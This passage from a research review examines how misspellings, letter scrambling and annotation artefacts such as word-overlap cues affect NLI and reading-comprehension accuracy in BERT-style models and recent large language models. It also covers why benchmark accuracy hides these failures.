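| robustnesss | robust + ness + s |

Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself. "Communicate" and "s" together preserve the meaning of "communicates", and an extra "s" at the end of "robustness" leaves the useful pieces intact. But in "natuee", one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with three that have little to do with nature and that rarely, if ever, appear in that combination in the model's training data. The later layers must then recover the intended word from the pieces and the context. When every word in the passage has an error, the context is damaged as well.

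The effect also depends on which word has the error. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT classified short film reviews as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.0% with one typo in the word that most influenced the prediction, 86.1% with one in a random word, and 91.7% with one in the least influential word. A test that alters every word will always alter the influential ones.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that WordPiece was the reason for BERT's fragility, but in their own comparison BERT did worse on misspelled text without it. They tested BERT on judging how similar two sentences are, using a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect. With a tenth of all characters mistyped, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.65. When they replaced WordPiece with a tokeniser that marks every unrecognised word as unknown, the score on the same noisy text was only 0.41, so splitting a misspelled word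 into fragments is evidently better than discarding it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BERT had been pre-trained with WordPiece and scored only 0.69 with the other tokeniser even on clean text.

A better way to test how much the tokeniser matters is to compare BERT with a version that reads characters. *CharacterBERT* (2020) did this on MedNLI, a medical NLI dataset. On clean text, the two models were less than one point apart. With 40% of the words in the test set misspelled, the character model was about five points ahead. Its score still fell as the errors increased, so the tokeniser accounts for only part of the damage.

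In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the extra length it adds to a text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 69.4% of 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark when they were clean, 64.2% with typos in 10% of the words, and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length as the typos added. Swaps broke up just as many tokens as typos, but the model solved 68.2% with them, more than with padding, so the two-point gap between padding and typos is not clear evidence that fragmentation does harm. The gap also means little because the same model, at the same error rate, lost 18 points to typos in the paper's main results and only 5 here.

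Their larger analysis is more convincing. Across 4,160 examples, the amount of fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer would turn into a wrong one. They also altered the models' internal computations on 100 problems per condition. Restoring the original tokens' vectors clearly helped only one of four models. Restoring both the vectors and the clean text's attention pattern recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three of the four. Restoring the attention pattern alone generally made things worse, since the positions the model attended to still held the wrong tokens.

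### Why did typos hurt more than swaps?

Keyboard typos did more harm than swapped letters on SQuAD, where RoBERTa scored 30.4% with typos and 46.1% with swaps. Aspillaga and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a typo changes one letter of a word and a swap moves two. They offer two hypotheses but confirm neither. The tokens of a swapped word may lie closer to those of the original in the model's vector space, or swaps may be more common in real writing, so the pre-training data would have contained more of them.

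Pre-training can't be the whole explanation. Match-LSTM, which had nothing like BERT's pre-training, shows the same gap, 17.8% against 9.4%. Typos also did more damage than swaps in six of seven cases for Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems, which were trained only on clean text.

A simpler explanation may be the way the errors are made. Belinkov and Bisk's swaps never move the first or last letter, so they skip all words of fewer than four letters, while their keyboard typos change every word. In the printed part of the Mongol passage, 25 of the 73 words have fewer than four letters. If Aspillaga and colleagues followed the same rule, their typo test altered about 50% more words than their swap test, including nearly every "the", "of" and "in". A typo also introduces a letter that doesn't belong, as Belinkov and Bisk point out, whereas a swap keeps all of the word's letters.

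The gap between typos and swaps mostly disappears when both tests alter the same number of words. With one altered word per hypothesis, Naik and colleagues found that the stacked BiLSTM did worse on swaps (43.0%) than on typos (47.7%), while each of their other three main systems scored within half a point on the two tests. Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words in each test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, typos hurt all four of their small open models more than swaps did, but only by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Different models and tasks could account for some of this. Repeating the SQuAD typo test with short words left alone would settle the question.

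### Scrambled text after 2020

Three years later, GPT-4 did much better on the full shuffle that BERT and RoBERTa had failed on. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) asked it to restore scrambled sentences, such as one beginning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed at least 95% of the differences from the original even when the letters of every word were fully shuffled, though numerals were left intact.

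They also tested question answering on 346 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence of evidence. The questions were about news from 2023, so the models were unlikely to know the answers already. Their measure works like above-chance retention, except that the floor is the model's accuracy when random letters replace those of the evidence, which is what it can achieve by guessing or from memory. GPT-4 retained 87.8% with fully shuffled evidence. Other models of the time did about as well as GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse under the full shuffle. Results were similar on scrambled algebra problems, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

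Choosing among a few options is easier than copying an exact span from a scrambled paragraph, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 3% to 6% from 2020. Still, GPT-4 also uses subword tokens, and full shuffling breaks those up about as thoroughly as possible. This fragmentation makes text harder to process, but a model can evidently learn to handle it. Cao and colleagues could not determine how GPT-4 did so. They suggest that its training may have included text with many errors or exercises in repairing damaged text, or that the ability comes with scale.

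People read a scrambled word mainly by its form and turn to context when the form isn't enough. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also rely mainly on word form. Some attention heads specialise in processing word form, and these heads work in much the same way however badly the word is scrambled.

### Ordinary typos in current models

Recent models still lose accuracy to ordinary typos. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on four benchmarks covering passages, common sense and mathematics. With 10% of the words altered, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% for keyboard typos and to 85.8% for swaps. With extended reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% on clean text to 75.8% with typos and 81.8% with swaps. Adding filler such as "um" had almost no effect on the four small open models.

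Accuracy fell most on mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the small models on clean text, fell from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K with swaps, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on BoolQ. A passage often repeats information, but a mathematics problem usually gives each number only once. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the GSM8K failures to numbers. Some of these may not be failures of understanding, because an error inside a number can change the problem, for example by turning 15 into 51.

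Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by not altering numbers. They tested 18 open models in up to twelve languages, with typos that imitate how people type. NLI was again among the less affected tasks. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen3 models' accuracy barely changed on XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models also handled these human-like typos better than random ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the pre-training data contained similar mistakes, an explanation that Aspillaga and colleagues proposed for natural errors in 2020.

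Correcting misspelled input with a spellchecker has worked poorly so far. When Belinkov and Bisk ran French text with natural errors through Google Translate, the translation score fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and running Google's own spellchecker before translating raised it only to 21.4. For Czech, the spellchecker made the translation slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues report that neither spellchecking nor asking a language model to repair the text reliably restored accuracy in their tests. Fine-tuning on misspelled text is another option, but it also has problems.

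## Do the models answer from surface cues?

The models answer partly from surface cues. A classifier that never receives the premise can label more than half of MultiNLI's pairs correctly. BERT predicted entailment for 88% of test pairs whose hypothesis reused the premise's words without following from it. Eight large language models tested in 2026 kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI after all nouns were removed from both sentences. But the same models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of new pairs that lacked the best-known cues, so they can also answer without those cues.

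### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

SNLI, an earlier dataset of about 570,000 pairs, has image captions as premises. As with MultiNLI, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for each of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that the workers fell into habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses are:

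- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment).
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral).
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

The entailed sentence makes the details vaguer, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction adds "not". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. The individual items are sound and correctly labelled, but "not" and similar words occur so much more often in contradictions that a model can improve its accuracy by relying on them without checking the premise.

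To find words of this kind, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and label $l$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

A word twice as common under one label as in the dataset overall scores $\log 2$, and a word equally common under all three labels scores zero. In MultiNLI, "some" and "various" are associated with entailment, "because" and "popular" with neutral, and "nothing" with contradiction. Any single word can help classify only a small share of examples, since even the most frequent of the five strongest contradiction words appears in only 7.6% of contradictions.

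Weak cues are more predictive in combination, though. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MultiNLI pairs and 52.3% on mismatched ones, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a BiLSTM and got 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on matched MultiNLI. Their classifier beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tested. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses specifically for the dataset.

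Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines showed workers a premise about two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment.

To find out whether ordinary models use the cues in these datasets, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, a recurrent model with attention between the two sentences, scored 86.2% on the easy matched pairs and 59.3% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. They are probably right, but a model that relied only on the classifier's cues would have got every hard pair wrong, and ESIM got most of them right. Easy pairs can also be easy because the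 inference itself is simple, such as from "dog" to "animal".

### Removing the premise

Aspillaga and colleagues tested for artefacts by taking transformers trained on full pairs and deleting the premise from every development item. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| BERT | 35.5 | 35.7 |
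| XLNet | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| RoBERTa | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| Always the most common label | 35.4 | 35.2 |

They take the low transformer scores as proof that these models relate the two sentences to each other, and the higher BiLSTM scores as a sign that the older models exploit artefacts.

The conclusion about the transformers doesn't follow. A model could rely entirely on cues in the hypothesis when given a full pair, but predict the most common label whenever the premise is missing. It would score 35.4% on the matched pairs, the same as XLNet, and the test would not detect its reliance on those cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) rejects this kind of test for the same reason. A model trained on pairs has had no training on inputs without a premise, so its behaviour on them may reflect the unfamiliar format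 rather than how it handles ordinary pairs.

The scores look like those of models that gave one label nearly every time. Random guessing would score about 33.3%, and all six transformer scores are above 35%. On the mismatched pairs, the scores are half a point above the most common label's share, so the models must have varied their answers at least occasionally. Aspillaga and colleagues don't report how often the models predicted each label, so we can't tell whether they nearly always gave the same one.

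A high score on this test is stronger evidence that a model relies on the hypothesis than a low score is that it doesn't. The stacked BiLSTM's 45.2% can only come from the hypothesis, because the test deletes the premise. The test may also detect this reliance more easily in the BiLSTM, which encodes each sentence separately. Deleting the premise leaves its hypothesis vector unchanged but alters a transformer's representation of the hypothesis.

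Transformers can learn surface cues. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it scored 70%.

### Changing the premise instead

A better test keeps the format familiar and changes what the premise says. Elazar and colleagues replace the premise $p$ with a premise $p'$ from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences then have nothing to do with each other, so the right label is almost always neutral. (They checked 50 swapped MultiNLI pairs by hand, and an attentive model should have changed its answer on all of them.) Their measure is the share of predictions that change, counting only pairs that the model $f$ did not label neutral to begin with:

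$$\Pr\big(f(p', h) \neq f(p, h) \;\big|\; f(p, h) \neq \text{neutral}\big)$$

Across ten datasets, reliance on one half of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and models did not always use the cues available to them. GPT-3 became less attentive but more accurate as the number of examples in its prompt grew.

Srikanth and Rudinger took SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, in most cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premises by hand so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox through a green field, and in the edited one she rides it across the Sahara. A model that relies only on the hypothesis will repeat its old answer, because the hypothesis hasn't changed.

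RoBERTa, trained on full pairs, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, so it clearly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but their table shows 42% for neutral pairs that the edit had turned into entailments. Accuracy on the other five kinds of change ranged from 76% to 90%. With 50 pairs of each kind, that gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps hypotheses written to be neutral contain especially strong cues, such as an added purpose, that the model often fails to override.

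Aspillaga and colleagues may well be right about RoBERTa, at least in the weaker sense that it takes the premise into account. But it could still rely on surface cues, and swapping premises can't rule out cues that involve both sentences. A model that only checked whether the sentences share words would find little overlap with a random premise, switch to neutral, and pass the test.

### Three rules of thumb about overlap

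*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for cues that involve both sentences. HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that usually give the right answer.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
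| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run of words in its premise, but it isn't a grammatical unit, because "the actor" belongs with "near". "The artist slept" is a full clause, which is a grammatical unit, but the "if" means it may not be true.

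A model could learn these rules from MultiNLI's training data because they usually give the right label there. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in which all the hypothesis's words come from the premise and the label is entailment, and only 261 with a different label. For subsequences the counts are 1,274 and 72, and for constituents 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 word-overlap exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction.

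HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. For each heuristic, half of the pairs are entailments, where the heuristic gives the right answer, and half are not. The nouns and verbs combine sensibly, so a model can't do well just by rejecting absurd hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

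| Model | MultiNLI | Rule right: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Rule wrong: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller version) | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |

SPINN is a recurrent network that combines words in the order given by a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. The decomposable attention model matches words between the two sentences without information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

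ESIM labelled almost every example in HANS an entailment, so its average over all six parts was 50%, about what guessing would score. BERT did nearly the same, with a few exceptions, and averaged 55%. It was right on 39% of cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got none right when the template swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

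People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% on it, and three linguists who were unfamiliar with the project scored 97%. Unlike the models, the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the three rules.

HANS is strong evidence that BERT had learned to predict entailment from word overlap, but weaker evidence about how it reached 84% accuracy on MultiNLI. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, so a rule that requires full overlap would decide very few items. A looser tendency to predict entailment more often as overlap increases could affect far more of them. The results on tautologies and antonyms suggest that the models have this tendency.

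### Taking out the nouns

Removing words that a reader would need is another way to test how much a benchmark depends on meaning. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted classes of words from both sentences of the matched MultiNLI pairs. The smaller version of BERT scored 83.7% on intact pairs and 69.8% without nouns, so it kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. It scored 74.0% without verbs and 72.4% without adverbs.

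With the nouns removed, BERT correctly labelled one pair as entailment even though no reader could work that out from the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving." But some damaged pairs still have enough words to infer the label. For example, "To be sure, not all are" contradicts "Every single is a", whatever the missing nouns were. So part of the 72% is probably legitimate inference from the remaining words.

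Removing adverbs did almost as much harm as removing nouns, although the test set contains more than four times as many nouns as adverbs. This is probably because standard word-class taggers count "not" and "never" as adverbs. With only nouns and verbs left, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

Talman and colleagues repeated the experiment on ANLI, a dataset designed to contain fewer artefacts. Its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a model, which was BERT in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two. An annotator who just adds "not" to make a contradiction will usually fail, because the model has already learned that cue, so the cues that remain in ANLI are weaker.

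Removing nouns did much more damage on ANLI. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% in the first round and from 44.4% to 32.4%, just below chance, in the third. Word order also mattered more. Earlier studies had found that BERT-based classifiers kept much of their accuracy on several standard tasks when the words were shuffled, but RoBERTa scored 35.5% on shuffled first-round ANLI pairs.

Talman and colleagues attribute the contrast to ANLI's higher quality, but the datasets also differ in other ways. ANLI's premises are whole passages, and its first-round pairs contain about 28 nouns each, compared with about 8 in MultiNLI. Many of its items also depend on specific names or quantities. Comparing the two datasets can't separate these differences from the effect of cues.

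### Large language models on damaged pairs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, updated the experiment with eight large language models. Four are open (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and four run on their providers' servers (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). None was trained specifically for the task. Each received the two sentences and an instruction to answer in one word. The comparison models include RoBERTa, fine-tuned in the usual way.

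Damaged input pushed many of the models towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave one label to 96% of MultiNLI pairs, up from 63% on intact ones. A drop in accuracy then mixes two things, the loss of useful information and the drift towards one label. To remove the drift, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis adjust the score $s(y \mid x)$ that a model assigns to answer $y$ on item $x$ by subtracting the answer's average score over all $N$ items:

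$$s'(y \mid x) = s(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} s(y \mid x')$$

The answer with the highest adjusted score counts as the prediction. For DeepSeek, this raised the retention without nouns from 22% to 49%.

The next table shows above-chance retention in percent, with MultiNLI before the slash and the average of the three ANLI rounds after it. The scores for Mistral, Grok and RoBERTa are uncorrected.

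| Model | No nouns | Shuffled words | Only nouns and verbs | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 46 / 15 | 34 / 17 | 27 / 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 52 / 2 | 38 / 8 | 39 / 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 52 / 2 | 33 / 13 | 32 / 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 32 / 18 | 30 / 23 | 17 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 46 / 26 | 31 / 25 | 26 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 42 / 21 | 37 / 23 | 29 / 33 |
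| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 / 38 | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 72 / 24 | – | – | – |

Every system except Grok keeps 36% to 72% on MultiNLI without nouns and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

The last column is relevant to the premise-removal test of 2020. Without a premise, OLMo 3 32B keeps 39% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, an accuracy of about 55%, which is roughly what a hypothesis-only classifier achieves. A transformer that normally handles premise-hypothesis pairs can therefore use the hypothesis alone, once its preference for one label is corrected for. The same correction might have raised the scores of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, but nobody seems to have tried it.

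When the premise is missing, Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek keep more of their score on ANLI than on MultiNLI, although ANLI should have fewer cues. Five of the six models also do better on ANLI with no premise than with both sentences stripped of nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the models use ANLI's remaining weak cues. Another possible explanation is that the models already know the relevant facts. Most ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, and a model that knows the facts can often tell whether a hypothesis is true without the premise.

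Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight models that reasons at length before answering, and it keeps almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MultiNLI, but in their table Mistral keeps 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI. Grok was tested on only 400 items per task, so sampling error alone could move its MultiNLI figure by about 13 points either way. Results from one such model are not enough to show that reasoning removes the gap between the two tasks.

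### Memorised items or surface cues?

MultiNLI has been on the web since 2017, so the language models may have met its test items during pre-training. A model that remembers an item might recognise it without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word did not occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen was right 29% of the time on MultiNLI and 27% to 34% on ANLI, so neither dataset stood out.
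- They measured how probable a model finds the rarest tokens of each item, since a text seen in training should contain fewer surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar.
- They searched the training data of OLMo 2, the previous generation, for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses turned up in 1% to 4% of cases.

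The familiar part of ANLI is evidently the Wikipedia text, not the benchmark items. ANLI is the more fragile dataset when words are missing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity protected a model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premise they had found with items whose premise they hadn't. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance.

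These checks are incomplete because the search finds only exact copies and the training data of most of the models is not public. They also don't show where the models learned the cues. OLMo 3 32B scores 89.3% on intact MultiNLI pairs without fine-tuning, while a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scores 87.8%. OLMo's pre-training data may have included MultiNLI's training pairs, which would have taught it the dataset's patterns without exposing it to any test items.

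The evidence from MultiNLI that models rely on surface cues is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split the pairs into easy and hard ones with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If cues keep accuracy up, removing nouns should lower accuracy less on easy pairs than on hard ones. It did for the two OLMo models, by 7.5 and 4.0 points, and slightly for Qwen. With only nouns and verbs left, easy pairs instead lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This also fits reliance on cues well, because that alteration removes cues such as "not", "no" and "never". But GPT-4o showed the opposite of the expected effect without nouns, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable effect.

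### New pairs with and without cues

The strongest evidence comes from 368 pairs that no model can have seen, because their premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. The first imitates MultiNLI, using examples from its training set. The second follows instructions that forbid the best-known cues, such as a negation in a contradiction. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answer, and only pairs where they agreed with it were kept. This left 168 pairs in the first style and 148 in the second. Each of the other 52 pairs consists of a sentence from a new article and its later revision.

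If the models only memorised MultiNLI, they should lose their robustness on all new pairs, whether MultiNLI-style or cue-free. If they use cues, they should stay robust on new MultiNLI-style pairs but lose some robustness on cue-free ones. The table gives retention in percent, with MultiNLI-style pairs before the slash and cue-free pairs after it.

| Model | No nouns | Only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|
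| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 / 42 | – |

All eight models do better on the imitations when the nouns are missing, and all seven that took the other test do better on the cue-free pairs when the function words are missing. Grok follows the pattern here too. Memorised test items can't explain these results. A general difference in difficulty between the two styles can't explain the reversal either, because it would favour the same style in both columns.

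The best-known cues account for only part of the robustness in the table. Without nouns, the models keep 37% to 57% even on the cue-free pairs, and for DeepSeek the difference between the styles is only 4 points. A good deal of the robustness therefore has other causes, such as the logic left in the remaining words or overlap between the sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention overlap as a cue that their classifier would miss.

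The size of the effect is uncertain as well. The imitations have stronger surface cues than MultiNLI, since the hypothesis-only classifier scores 65.5% on them and 54.3% on MultiNLI. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, which may itself affect the models' accuracy. Most pairs have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native speaker of English. All eight models were tested on the same few hundred items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments would be. Each task used only one wording of the instruction, always in English.

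### Solvable by cues is not the same as unable to infer

The eight models scored between 93.2% and 98.0% on intact cue-free pairs. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.9%, so the models can't have relied on the hypothesis's wording alone. But a model may use a cue where one is available and still draw the inference where none is. Correct answers on MultiNLI count the same either way, so a model's score can't show which method it used.

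The scores of 93% to 98% aren't a general measure of ability, because the screening removed every pair that a volunteer found doubtful. On ANLI, where people had tried to make a model answer wrongly, the same eight models scored between 51% and 78%. The cue-free pairs can also still contain the overlap cues that HANS was built to test.

A model can also answer without using the text if it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always guessing the most common answer, so the wording contains few usable cues. Yet the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence was removed, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI when the premise was removed. They kept 83% to 96% when only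 the nouns and verbs of the evidence were left.

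## Why does benchmark accuracy not show these failures?

Benchmark accuracy does not show these failures because test items come from the same collection process as training items. A surface cue that works on the training items also works on the test items, and the items where it fails are too few to lower the average much. Models with almost the same accuracy can behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT that scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On one part of HANS, the test set for word-overlap cues, the same copies scored between 5% and 55%.

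### The same habits on both sides of the split

In SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in entailed pairs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call this a systematic gap and note that it exists in both the training and test sets. These words don't rule out entailment, but a model that avoids predicting "entailment" whenever one of them appears will gain accuracy on both sets.

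MultiNLI's mismatched set doesn't reveal these failures either, because crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses in the same way as the matched set's, and the cues in them predict the labels almost as well. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on matched MultiNLI, mismatched MultiNLI and SNLI rose and fell together during training, with rank correlations above 0.95. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The correlations between these sets and most stress tests were much lower.

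### How little the exceptions count

In a hypothetical benchmark with two labels, a cue points to the right label on 90% of the items. A model that follows only the cue scores 90%. If we reverse the cue so that it points to the wrong label on 90% of the items, the same model scores 10%.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two kinds of item:

$$\text{Acc} = w A_c + (1 - w) A_b$$

Here $w$ is the share of items on which the cue is right, $A_c$ is the model's accuracy on those items, and $A_b$ is its accuracy on the items on which the cue is wrong. The table compares three invented models, with values in percent.

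| Invented model | $A_c$ | $A_b$ | Benchmark ($w = 0.9$) | Cue reversed ($w = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the cue | 100 | 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Ignores the cue | 90 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Mostly follows the cue | 98 | 50 | 93.2 | 54.8 |

The first two models tie on the benchmark, and the third beats both, although it gets half of the exceptions wrong. Improving accuracy on the exceptions by 10 points raises the benchmark score by only 1 point.

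Real exceptions can be much rarer than that. In MultiNLI's training data, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it fails on 261 of 392,702 pairs. If the proportion is the same in the matched development set, about 7 of its 9,815 pairs break the rule. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### A hundred copies of BERT

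McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the smaller version of BERT, all from the same pre-trained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training pairs. On MultiNLI, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all were wrong on 526.

The 100 copies differed far more on the HANS items where the overlap rules give the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent across the copies, with chance at 50%.

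| HANS items | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Lexical overlap, phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Lexical overlap, passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 |

Copies of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the same way can differ widely in how well they tell subject from object. The single copy tested in the original HANS study got none of the swapped sentences right, while another copy, one of 100 trained in the same way, got about two thirds of such items right. The first result therefore doesn't show that BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI can't make the distinction. But two thirds is only modestly better than guessing, so the 100 runs don't show that BERT had mastered it either.

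McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and that each copy ends up at one of them by chance. A follow-up by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error separated by higher error.

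### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the same source. If the models behave differently on other data, choosing by accuracy won't reliably pick the one we want.

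With underspecification, a model without the unwanted behaviour could score just as well, so some retrained copies have the behaviour and others don't. One of their examples of a real conflict between accuracy and good behaviour is an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carry information about the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignored them would probably score lower on such images, and we would expect every retrained copy to use them.

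Results on the swapped sentences in HANS fit underspecification, since accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across copies of the model. Underspecification seems a worse fit for the passive sentences, because every copy failed on them. But all the copies had the same pre-trained weights, which may have favoured the same mistake, so their shared failure doesn't prove that handling passives correctly conflicts with benchmark accuracy.

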